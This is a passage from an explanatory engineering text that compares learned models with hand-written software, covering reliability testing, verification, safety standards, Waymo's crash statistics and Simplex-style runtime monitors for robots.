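Wessel, Spuler and colleagues therefore compared ensembles in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026). For extreme heat over land, including record-breaking heat, the learned ensembles clearly beat ECMWF's physics ensemble in every region and at every forecast length tested, even after the physics forecasts were statistically corrected. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the result. This largely answers the objection for heat, but not for record cold or wind. ECMWF's own evaluators found that the AIFS captures extremes but underestimates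 or otherwise misjudges the strength of some types.

Learned weather models now predict the next few days better than the classical program, but they still depend on classical software for their starting point. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) explains that every conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which combines a short physics forecast with readings from satellites, aircraft and weather stations. The learned ensemble ECMWF introduced in 2026 starts from the same estimate, and *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes training such models on decades of similar estimates. ECMWF is now testing a model that forecasts directly from the observations.

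### Racing drones

A drone racing through gates must set its motor commands many times a second. The classical approach is to calculate a fast path in advance and then follow it with model predictive control or a similar method. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich compared this approach with a network they had trained by trial and error in simulation, using a reward for progress through the gates. The network flew better and coped better with effects missing from the mathematical model of the drone.

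The Zurich team concluded that the network won because it had a better objective, not because it optimised more thoroughly. A controller that follows a planned path tries to return to it after a gust of wind, even if a different route to the next gate would now be quicker. The network had no planned path to return to, so it could take the quicker route.

More recent results fit this explanation. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a race against other autonomous drones in Abu Dhabi and beat human champions. Its network sent commands directly to the motors. A race tests the cameras and vision software as well as the controller, so this is weaker evidence than the Zurich comparison. The pendulum network only learned to copy a classical optimiser's decisions, so its objective was no better and its only advantage was speed.

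These robot studies cover a few machines from a few laboratories, and a classical controller with a better model of the drone might match the learned one. But they show that a learned controller can outperform a classical one in a fair comparison, even when engineers know the physics well.

### Why learning won in some cases and lost in others

Topology optimisation and logic puzzles are completely specified problems, so a computer can check any answer and a good classical program can work on them directly. A network trained on such problems may find equally good answers sooner, but its speed should be compared with that of a classical program that stops as soon as its answer is good enough. The network is sometimes still faster, as in the heat-conductivity example, where it was faster by a factor of 3.6.

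Classical weather models and drone controllers solve approximations, because no computer can calculate every cloud or predict exactly how air will flow around a drone at full speed. Their results can be checked against real outcomes, such as the next day's temperature or a drone's race time. A model that learns from many such outcomes can correct errors that the classical program makes every time. Both fields also have an enormous supply of examples, from decades of weather records and from simulators that can run as many flights as engineers want.

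A learned model is therefore most likely to be more accurate than the classical program where that program makes large, systematic errors and there are plenty of examples to learn them from. Even then, a network may be unnecessary. In the radar problem, a Kalman filter with 31 well-chosen numbers tracked the targets more accurately than the network did. Where the two methods are equally accurate, a learned model can still be the better choice if it is faster and the company will use it often enough to justify training it.

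The pump alarm meets only half of this description. A limit on RMS velocity is a crude way to tell that a bearing is about to fail, so a better alarm could exist. But the fleet provides only four examples a year. Foundation models struggled to beat one-line formulas at anomaly detection, which suggests that general training doesn't easily make up for having so few examples.

### A fair test for the pump

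To compare a network with the best rule it can build, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Before running anything, write down which result will decide the matter, such as the number of failures caught at least an hour before the bearing seizes.
2. Choose strong classical opponents. Besides the fixed RMS limit, these should include a separate limit for each pump and the detector that looks for knocks at the calculated fault frequencies. Ask someone who knows these methods well to build them.
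3. Give both sides the same training recordings and a similar amount of time for tuning.
4. Set both alarms to the same number of needless stops, for example ten a year on recordings of healthy pumps.
5. Test them on failures from pumps and dates that nobody used for training or tuning, and use those failures only once.
6. Time both on the pump's own microcontroller, from the sensor reading to the stop.
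7. Add up the cost of labelling, training, installing and maintaining each alarm.
8. Report every test failure, including those that both alarms missed and any recordings left out.

Step 4 prevents the most common kind of unequal comparison. If the network catches seven of eight failures with 30 needless stops, and the rule catches five with five needless stops, the company can't tell which is better. If it limits both to ten needless stops, it can directly compare how many failures each catches.

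Only failures on which the two alarms disagree help to rank them. If the alarms were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and six in a row would favour the same alarm only about 3% of the time. If they disagree on one failure in four, the company would need about 24 failures to see six disagreements, which would take six years. A manufacturer that monitored 10,000 such pumps could collect 24 failures in about six weeks, so the company might do better to ask the manufacturer for recordings than to wait for its own.

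The company can check the cost much sooner. Suppose the network costs 60,000 dollars more than the rule and catches one extra failure every two years. At 20,000 dollars per failure, it saves 10,000 dollars a year and repays the difference after six years, provided the pumps and sensors stay in service that long.

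## Showing that a component is reliable enough

A fair comparison can show that a network detects more failing bearings than the RMS limit does, but not that either detects enough. Detecting seven failures out of eight is better than detecting five, but the company might still not want to rely on an alarm with that record for 200 pumps.

A program's accuracy on a test set is the share of stored examples it gets right. Its reliability is the probability that it does its job for a stated time, or on a stated number of occasions, in the conditions where people use it. The two can differ widely. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 76% to 83%. When Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, the AUC was 63%, and at a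 threshold within Epic's recommended range the model missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

Darvishi warns that a model trained on laboratory recordings can also fail after small changes to the equipment, such as a change in the sensor's mounting or the device's enclosure. Darvishi also advises testing the model together with the logic that turns its scores into actions, since classifying one window of data correctly doesn't guarantee a reliable alarm. For the pump, that means testing everything from the sensor to the switch that cuts the motor.

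### The number of failures a test needs

Suppose an alarm misses each failing bearing with probability $p$. The chance that it nevertheless catches $n$ in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If it does catch them all, the engineer can rule out any $p$ so large that this result would have had less than a 5% chance. The borderline is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

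The approximation works because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. Solving it for $p$ gives the limit already used for missed deadlines. After $n$ trials without a failure, the failure probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

To show that its alarm misses fewer than 1% of failing bearings, the company needs 299 real failures without a miss, which would take 75 years. Other targets give these figures:

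| Share of failures the alarm may miss | Failures needed without a miss | Time for 200 pumps | Time for 10,000 pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 3 years | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 29 | 7 years | 8 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 75 years | 18 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 years | 15 years |

If the alarm misses one bearing along the way, the 1% target takes 473 failures instead of 299, or 118 years.

The middle rows correspond to requirements in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard grades a protective function that acts less than once a year by how often it fails when needed. It can fail at most 10% of the time for the lowest grade and 1% for the next one up. These limits apply to the sensor, processor and switch together.

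Needless stops are much easier to test, because healthy pumps are plentiful. The company allows ten a year across the fleet, or one per 20 pump-years. By the same rule, 60 pump-years without a needless stop would show that the alarm meets this limit, and the fleet of 200 pumps accumulates that much running time in about 110 days.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble future use. If most of the 299 bearings came from one bad batch, the company would learn little about how the alarm performs on other bearings. The company needs 299 failures to claim, from testing alone, that the alarm misses fewer than 1% of failures, whether the alarm is a neural network or a threshold set by an engineer.

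### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

For some systems, even 0.1% is far too high. Aircraft designers have traditionally aimed for a failure probability of around one in a billion per flight for the functions that keep a plane in the air. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to confirm such a figure for a ten-hour flight. The system would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for one failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

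Faster testing rarely helps, because tests usually run no faster than real use. If a program received only one input a day and a tester could try each input in a tenth of a second, the wait would fall to 1.3 years. But a flight controller, like the pump alarm, receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. The pump company could replay 299 recorded failures in an afternoon, but it would first need 75 years to record them.

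Butler and Finelli also considered an alternative, which is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs early in debugging and on fewer than 0.08% after five more bug fixes. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

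Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the component and use the majority output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance that the system fails in that hour could be as high as one in 100. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, presumably because people find the same cases difficult.

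An engineer can't check independence by testing either. In another example from Butler and Finelli, three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours might fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so the engineer might assume independence and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a good record should lead an engineer to believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees $t$ hours without a failure should put the chance of surviving another $s$ hours at

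$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After a component has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only 50%. A 1,000-hour test can make an engineer confident that the component will last a million hours only if the engineer was nearly confident of that before the test, so the confidence has to come from other evidence.

These results concern extreme reliability, and more modest claims can be testable. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A standard has to cover every case, so it is unlikely to require such a number, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to measure and reduce a risk. The pump company, for example, can measure needless stops within a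 year, whether or not a standard requires it.

### What hand-written code lets an engineer check

An engineer who can't wait 75 years can examine how the program works. With a hand-written alarm this produces a good deal of evidence.

The engineer can begin by tracing every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and every line of code back to a requirement. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, requires this for critical functions. Tracing exposes unimplemented requirements and code that serves no requirement, such as the obsolete routine at Knight Capital.

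The next tests check the boundaries. A window of 1,000 readings, each a 16-bit number, has too many possible values to test them all. But the threshold rule reduces the window to one number and compares it with one limit, so a tester knows that mistakes are likely near that limit. A sine-wave vibration with a peak of 7.06 mm/s has an RMS of 4.99 mm/s, and the pump should keep running. At a peak of 7.08 mm/s, the RMS is 5.01 mm/s, and the pump should stop.

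The largest possible input is another boundary. Suppose the programmer stores velocity in hundredths of a millimetre per second and adds up the squares in an ordinary 32-bit integer, which holds values up to about 2.1 billion. At an RMS of 5 mm/s, the sum is 250 million and fits. Just above 14.6 mm/s, the sum is too large, and on most processors it wraps round to a negative number. The alarm would then work for moderate shaking but let the pump run when the shaking was worst. One test at the top of the sensor's range would reveal the fault.

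Engineers can prove that a program has no mistakes of this kind, as well as test for them. A static analyser works out the range of values each variable could take and checks that none can overflow. In 2003 the analyser Astrée took under an hour and a half to prove that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contained no such run-time errors.

Proofs of full correctness take much more effort, but there is good evidence that they work. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) fed randomly generated programs to compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions, and found more than 325 bugs. One compiler, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof of correctness for its central part, and they found no wrong translations there in about six years of processor time. The few bugs they found in CompCert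 were in parts the proof didn't cover.

A fix can also be confined to the cases that need it. Suppose a tester unplugs the sensor, the readings drop to zero, and the alarm lets the pump run. The program has met its specification, which didn't mention broken sensors. An engineer adds a line that raises a warning when the motor is on and the RMS is below 0.1 mm/s. The line affects only windows with an RMS below 0.1 mm/s, so earlier test results for other windows remain valid. Confining a fix gets harder as rules accumulate and interact, but for a short program it is a large advantage.

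Tests and proofs can show that the program follows the rule, but not that bearings fail only after their vibration passes 5.0 mm/s. Finding out how good the rule is requires data from real failures.

### Ariane 5 and the wrong requirements

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited. The inquiry board traced the loss to software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4.

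The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum value of 32,767. Engineers had protected four of seven such conversions against overflow. They left the other three unprotected to save processor time, after judging that those values couldn't get too large. They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast.

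When the number overflowed, the unit shut itself down, as it was designed to do after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The routine that failed did nothing useful after lift-off on Ariane 5. It was still running because of a requirement from Ariane 4, where it allowed the countdown to restart quickly after a late hold.

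The board blamed errors of specification and design. The code did what its Ariane 4 requirements called for, but the Ariane 5 requirements for the unit left out the new rocket's trajectory, and nobody had tested the unit with a realistic simulation of it. Hand-written code can therefore fail under what machine learning calls a distribution shift. Unlike with a learned model, though, an engineer who had asked about the new range of velocities could have calculated the result in advance.

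Wrong requirements are a common cause of serious software faults. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, studied 387 errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft software. The safety-related errors came mostly from requirements that didn't match what the spacecraft needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Any claim that hand-written code is more reliable therefore depends on how well someone understands what the code should do.

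### What a learned model lacks

A network that reads raw vibration has no complete specification to trace, only training examples. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because a single recording runs every line of the multiply-and-add loop. A plain network therefore has no untested branch that could contain a bug. But its mistakes occur at combinations of readings that nobody can list, so the tester doesn't know where the boundaries between correct and incorrect results are.

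The network's behaviour in new conditions is also hard to predict. If a technician refits a sensor on a soft pad that lets through only half the vibration, every RMS reading halves, and a limit of 5.0 mm/s works like a limit of 10 mm/s. That is dangerous, but an engineer can calculate the effect. The pad would also damp some frequencies more than others, and nobody could say how the network would respond to the altered signal without testing it.

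Retraining is a less predictable repair than editing a line of code. When the company adds one missed failure to the training data, all 770 weights in Ney and Wehn's smallest network could change. The new version might catch the ninth bearing but miss the third, which the old one had caught. Amazon researchers measured this effect for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021) and found that a more accurate new model still got some pictures wrong that the old one had got right. The company can replay its stored failures after every retraining, but a test on only eight recordings could miss many new mistakes. Strictly, the count towards 299 starts again with each version, as it does for hand-written code unless the engineer can show that an edit didn't affect the other cases.

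A simulator can supply some of the missing evidence. The simulated safety check that Cao and colleagues used for their small controllers gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, with a stated level of confidence. Failure here means breaking a safety limit or performing too poorly. The check relies on the same reasoning as the $3/n$ rule, but a simulator can quickly run the 3,000 flights needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, if none of them fails.

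They also widened the range of starting states step by step until the controller no longer passed, which established the range where the guarantee holds. That range is a partial specification of the kind the Ariane 5 team needed. The guarantee covers only the simulated machine, with simulated noise of 5% on the sensors and 1% on the motors, and a real drone may behave differently. It also covers only the exact network tested, and Cao and colleagues point out that compressing a network afterwards, for example by storing its weights in fewer bits, voids the guarantee.

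### Drift and upkeep

A model that passes every test can still get worse, even if nobody changes it, because the conditions it works in change. For example, pumps age and suppliers change the bearing grease. Engineers call this drift.

Sculley and colleagues described the upkeep problem in 2015, from experience at Google. One difficulty, which they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is that when one input to a model shifts, the best weights for all the other inputs may shift too. They recommended monitoring whether the mix of a model's answers still matches the mix of true outcomes, and setting limits that trigger an alert.

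Later measurements suggest that drift is normal. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from fields including healthcare, transport and finance, and tracked their errors over time after training. The models got worse in 91% of cases. Some declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, so a model that works well in its first year may still fail in its second. The study didn't include hand-written rules, which can also go out of date.

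The pump company can watch for one kind of drift by counting needless stops. At ten a year, it should expect fewer than one a month. Four or more in a month would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so that many would justify an investigation. The company can also track each pump's average RMS and look for a jump after maintenance, which might mean somebody moved the sensor.

Missed failures are much harder to monitor. If the alarm's catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, the company would see about two misses a year instead of one every two or three years, and might take more than a year to notice the change. It could test the sensor and the RMS rule at any time by shaking the housing at a known strength. To test a network, it would need recordings of real failures under the new conditions, which it wouldn't have.

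This upkeep belongs in the cost comparison. When the pumps change, someone has to review the threshold. A network needs the same review, plus new labels, retraining and a repeat of the acceptance tests, including the timing tests if its size has changed.

### Proofs about neural networks

It is possible to prove things about learned models, and for the simplest ones it is easy. Suppose training produces an alarm that stops the pump when

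$$0.6 \times \text{RMS} + 0.1 \times \text{peak} > 4$$

where the peak is the largest swing in the window. The peak is never smaller than the RMS, so the left side is always at least 0.7 times the RMS. Any window with an RMS of 5.8 mm/s or more gives at least 4.06 and stops the pump. The two weights came from data, yet the proof takes one line, because the inputs mean something to an engineer.

A verification tool does something similar with ranges for a neural network. If one input to a unit lies between 1.0 and 1.1, another lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the unit computes twice the first minus the second, the result must lie between 1.3 and 1.7. The tool passes such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the whole final range is on the correct side of the decision limit, this proves that the output is too, for every input in the starting range.

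The ranges tend to grow too wide to be useful, because the tool treats values as independent when they aren't. It then has to split the problem into cases, depending on whether each unit's output is zero or positive. A network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ cases. Good tools can skip nearly all of them, but the time needed can still become extremely long.

Katz and colleagues (2017) checked properties of networks of that size in *Reluplex*. They studied an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, in which 45 networks of 300 units each replaced a lookup table of about two gigabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. They proved, for example, that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "no action needed" stays within a fixed limit. They found that one of the networks violated another property,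 so the tool can also find bugs.

The tools have since grown much stronger. One called α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, and can handle some image networks with millions of weights. It typically proves only modest things about them, such as that the answer for one particular photograph won't change if every pixel gets slightly lighter or darker. No tool can prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians, and this limits the proofs more than computing power does.

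For the pump network, an engineer could try to prove that adding a small amount of sensor noise to the readings from a recorded failure never cancels the alarm. The proof would be useful, but it would cover only recorded failures. It would also have to apply to the version of the network that runs on the microcontroller, because rounding can change the result when the output is close to the alarm limit.

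### What safety standards require

Traditional safety standards assume engineers can state requirements and trace them into code. DO-178C bases the amount of checking software needs on how bad a failure would be, but sets no failure rate. Committees have spent several years working out what should replace tracing when a component learns its behaviour from data.

In aviation, the European regulator EASA published guidance in 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist or work alongside people. Under its approach, called "learning assurance", a developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data cover them, gives evidence that the model works on new data from those conditions, and checks that the installed version behaves like the trained one. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for consultation. The industry standard,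 which SAE calls ARP6983 and its European partner EUROCAE calls ED-324, was still a draft in 2025. Its first edition concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before installation and stay fixed afterwards, so a model that kept learning in flight would fall outside it.

For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends two existing standards to cover AI, one on faults in a car's electronics and one on systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation. A carmaker has to analyse how gaps in its data could cause harm, set safety requirements for the model, and monitor it in use. The carmaker must also put together an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard and with less agreement.

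Industrial equipment such as the pumps comes under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. The two-weight alarm could plausibly belong to the first class, while a network that takes raw vibration data as input would need more than those standards. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, but it was also in draft in 2025.

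According to Martín and colleagues, one method in TR 5469 is to run several different networks on the same input and combine their outputs by voting. This is the multi-version idea again, and it has the same weakness. If three networks are trained on the same four bearing failures, they will probably all miss a fifth kind of failure, however different their designs. Voting may still remove scattered errors, but the company shouldn't calculate the risk by multiplying the networks' small error probabilities together.

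### Waymo's 271 million miles

The $3/n$ rule also gives learned systems a way to prove themselves, if they get enough use. Waymo's driverless taxis depend heavily on learned models to recognise what is around them and predict what it will do. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. These are its results against a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

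| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. Chance can't explain the gap, because even if Waymo was lucky, its true rate is unlikely to be above about eight such crashes over the same distance. In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided an injury, counting one person for each crash that didn't happen.

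Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but it publishes the data behind them, and an outside study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, looked at about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, which leaves some room for error.

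Only Waymo can make such a case at present, because American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not how many miles the cars drive. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes by Cruise, 10 by Zoox and 10 by other companies, but couldn't calculate crash rates for them without the mileage.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. The comparison covers city streets in places with little or no snow and leaves out motorways. It also pools many versions of the software, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few miles for each. The results reflect the whole service, including hand-written parts and the remote staff who can advise the cars.

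Deaths are even rarer. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) used the $3/n$ rule to calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they matched the American average, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

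A system with a good average record can still have a specific fault. CBT News reports several recent recalls and federal scrutiny of particular incidents. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin had reported further cases after an earlier update meant to fix the problem. A crash rate is the wrong measure of whether a car follows a rule as clear as "stop for a school bus with flashing lights", so the company has to test that behaviour directly.

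Waymo could build this record because ordinary driving produces many chances to fail. Human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance. The pump company would need about 250 years to see 1,000 bearing failures, and a manufacturer with 10,000 pumps would need five years. Waymo also had to put its cars on the road before most of this evidence existed, so it relied at first on simulation, supervised driving and a written safety case. Anyone who installs a learned pump alarm would have to start from similarly incomplete evidence.

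## Dividing the work between learned and hand-written parts

A company that can't yet show a learned model is reliable can still use it for part of a job and leave the rest to hand-written code that the company can check. Engineers commonly divide the work in one of five ways, which differ mainly in what happens when the model is wrong.

### Learned perception with a classical controller

A network can turn camera images into a few quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle, and a classical controller can then act on them. This suits jobs where nobody can write explicit rules for perception but the control step follows from known physics. For example, a car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. At 15 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 22.5 metres. A short program can do the calculation, and an engineer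 can test it at every speed the car can reach.

Those tests assume that the program receives the right distance. If the network estimates that an obstacle is 30 metres away when it is 20, the program will calculate that the car has enough room to stop, and the car will hit the obstacle. The engineer still has to measure the network's errors and leave a margin for them.

Stanford's driverless car Stanley, which won a 132-mile desert race in 2005, limited the harm such errors could do. Its lasers reliably mapped only about the first 22 metres of ground. To see further, the software used a learned classifier to search the camera image for ground similar to what the lasers had just found drivable. The lasers supplied fresh labels throughout the race. The software steered by the laser map and used the classifier's result only to decide whether the car could go faster.

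### A slow model above a fast loop

A large model may be too slow to keep a machine stable but fast enough to choose where it goes. An autopilot typically corrects a drone's tilt hundreds of times a second, but choosing a direction can take much longer.

*LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides the work this way on a drone. A vision-language-action model with 256 million parameters, running on a Jetson AGX Orin, turns a camera image into either a short guidance command, in about 51 milliseconds, or a description of the scene for a human operator, in 150 to 165 milliseconds. The ordinary autopilot keeps the drone level.

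About 94% of the time for a command goes to processing the image and the instruction, before the model produces any output. Each further piece of output adds only 1.4 milliseconds, so shortening the commands would barely reduce the total time. Using a smaller image or a faster image encoder might reduce it more.

The drone may not achieve both rates at once. Williams and colleagues calculate each rate from the time for a single query, so either rate alone would keep the model constantly busy. Achieving both, as they report for the combined schedule, would require the computer to run two queries in parallel without slowing either. If the queries had to take turns, the model could produce ten commands and three descriptions per second. The timings also exclude the camera, autopilot and motors, so the drone's full reaction takes longer than 51 milliseconds.

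With this arrangement, the drone stays level even if the model responds late or crashes, as long as the autopilot has a rule for missing commands, such as hovering after half a second without one. But the autopilot alone won't stop the model from steering the drone into a tree.

The robot maker Figure described a similar division for its humanoid robots in 2025. In its Helix system, a model with 7 billion parameters interprets images and instructions 7 to 9 times a second, and a network with 80 million parameters turns the result into movements 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure added a third network, which runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. The company says this network replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code. The fast loop can therefore be learned too, especially for a skill like walking, which a network can practise in simulation.

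### A correction with a size limit

Sometimes a classical controller does a job adequately but makes the same error again and again. A network can learn to correct its output, and one line of hand-written code can limit the correction to a range from $-L$ to $L$:

$$\text{command} = \text{classical command} + \min(\max(\text{correction}, -L),\ L)$$

Suppose a classical controller maintains the pressure in a water main by setting a pump to 1,500 revolutions per minute, and $L$ is 50. Whatever the network calculates, the pump will run at between 1,450 and 1,550. If the engineers can show that the pressure stays safe whenever the speed is within 50 of the classical command, they don't have to prove anything about the network.

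The limit also restricts how much the network can help. If the best speed is 1,600, the network can't reach it. The classical controller also has to work on its own. The one on the drone that crashed couldn't, and corrections from a micro neural policy didn't prevent the crash. Small errors can also add up. A car whose steering is always one degree off will leave its lane within seconds unless the classical controller corrects for it.

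In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested a limit on a network's whole command. The network drove a rover along a corridor and normally commanded a speed of at most 1 metre a second. To imitate a cyberattack, they doubled its output. The rover began to weave from side to side. Whenever it came close to a wall, hand-written code cut its speed to 1.5 or 1 metre a second, depending on the distance. The rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. This was a demonstration on one course, so it doesn't establish how often the limit would work.

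### A proposal that exact code checks

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, a power grid operator has to choose how much each power station generates so that supply meets demand without overloading any line. A neural network can quickly propose values, and ordinary code can check them against the grid's equations and limits. If the proposal fails the check, a slower classical program repairs it or solves the problem from scratch. A wrong guess slows the calculation but doesn't change the result, as with a processor's branch prediction.

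How much time the network saves depends on how often its proposals pass. If a proposal and its check take $t_1$, the classical program takes $t_2$, and a share $p$ of proposals pass, the average time is

$$t_1 + (1-p)\,t_2$$

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that an AI agent improved one such grid network, raising its share of feasible solutions from 14% to over 88%. With invented times of 0.2 seconds for $t_1$ and 10 seconds for $t_2$, this would cut the average time from 8.8 seconds to 1.4.

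The slowest case would still take 10.2 seconds, which is longer than running the classical program alone. The arrangement therefore saves computing time on average but doesn't help a system meet a hard deadline. The guarantee also covers only what the code checks, so a proposal can respect every limit of the grid and still cost more than the best solution.

Chip designers use exact checks in the same way. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the same agent proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. The new circuit had to pass a correctness check before Google included it in the design of an AI chip. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 275 papers on AI in software and chip design, and concludes that adoption depends more on having good ways to verify a model's output than on how capable the model is.

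The pump company would have to wait an hour to check a prediction that a bearing will seize within an hour.

### Simplex: a monitor with a simple backup

A robot's controller can't wait to see whether each action turns out well, so a program checks before the action whether a simple backup controller could still return the robot to safety afterwards. This arrangement, called Simplex, has three parts: a high-performance controller (which may be a neural network), a simple verified controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the robot in each cycle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, because the network may be the better controller but keeps control only while the monitor selects it.

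The monitor's decision depends on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. A rover moving at 3 metres a second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 1.5 metres to stop, so if it is one metre from a wall, its state is unrecoverable even though it hasn't hit anything. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the rover can travel another 0.3 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch to the backup once the wall is less than 1.8 metres away.

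*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measured how early a monitor has to act on a real robot. The robot had to stay within one metre of a planned path. The monitor predicted the robot's position and heading twenty times a second. It switched to a simple path-following program if that program might not be able to recover from the predicted state. The researchers injected faults into the main controller.

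In 4,000 simulations with idealised physics, the robot never left the one-metre margin, even though the monitor looked only one cycle, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. The real robot needed much more warning. These totals combine all the curves and backup controllers they tested:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Times the backup took over | Times the robot left the margin | Largest distance from the path |
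|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The likely reason is that real wheels slip and real motors take time to respond, and the monitor's equations included neither effect. The mathematical guarantee therefore applied only to the idealised robot. The evidence for the real robot is 70 test takeovers without a violation, which by the $3/n$ rule shows that fewer than about 4% would fail under similar conditions.

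A monitor that looks further ahead is more cautious, so it may interrupt the main controller when nothing would have gone wrong. Interruptions were rare here. The researchers also tested a network that had learned to drive by copying a person, with a monitor that looked 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs on an urban track, the backup took over about once per run, for around a second each time, not counting the start and end of the track. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path.

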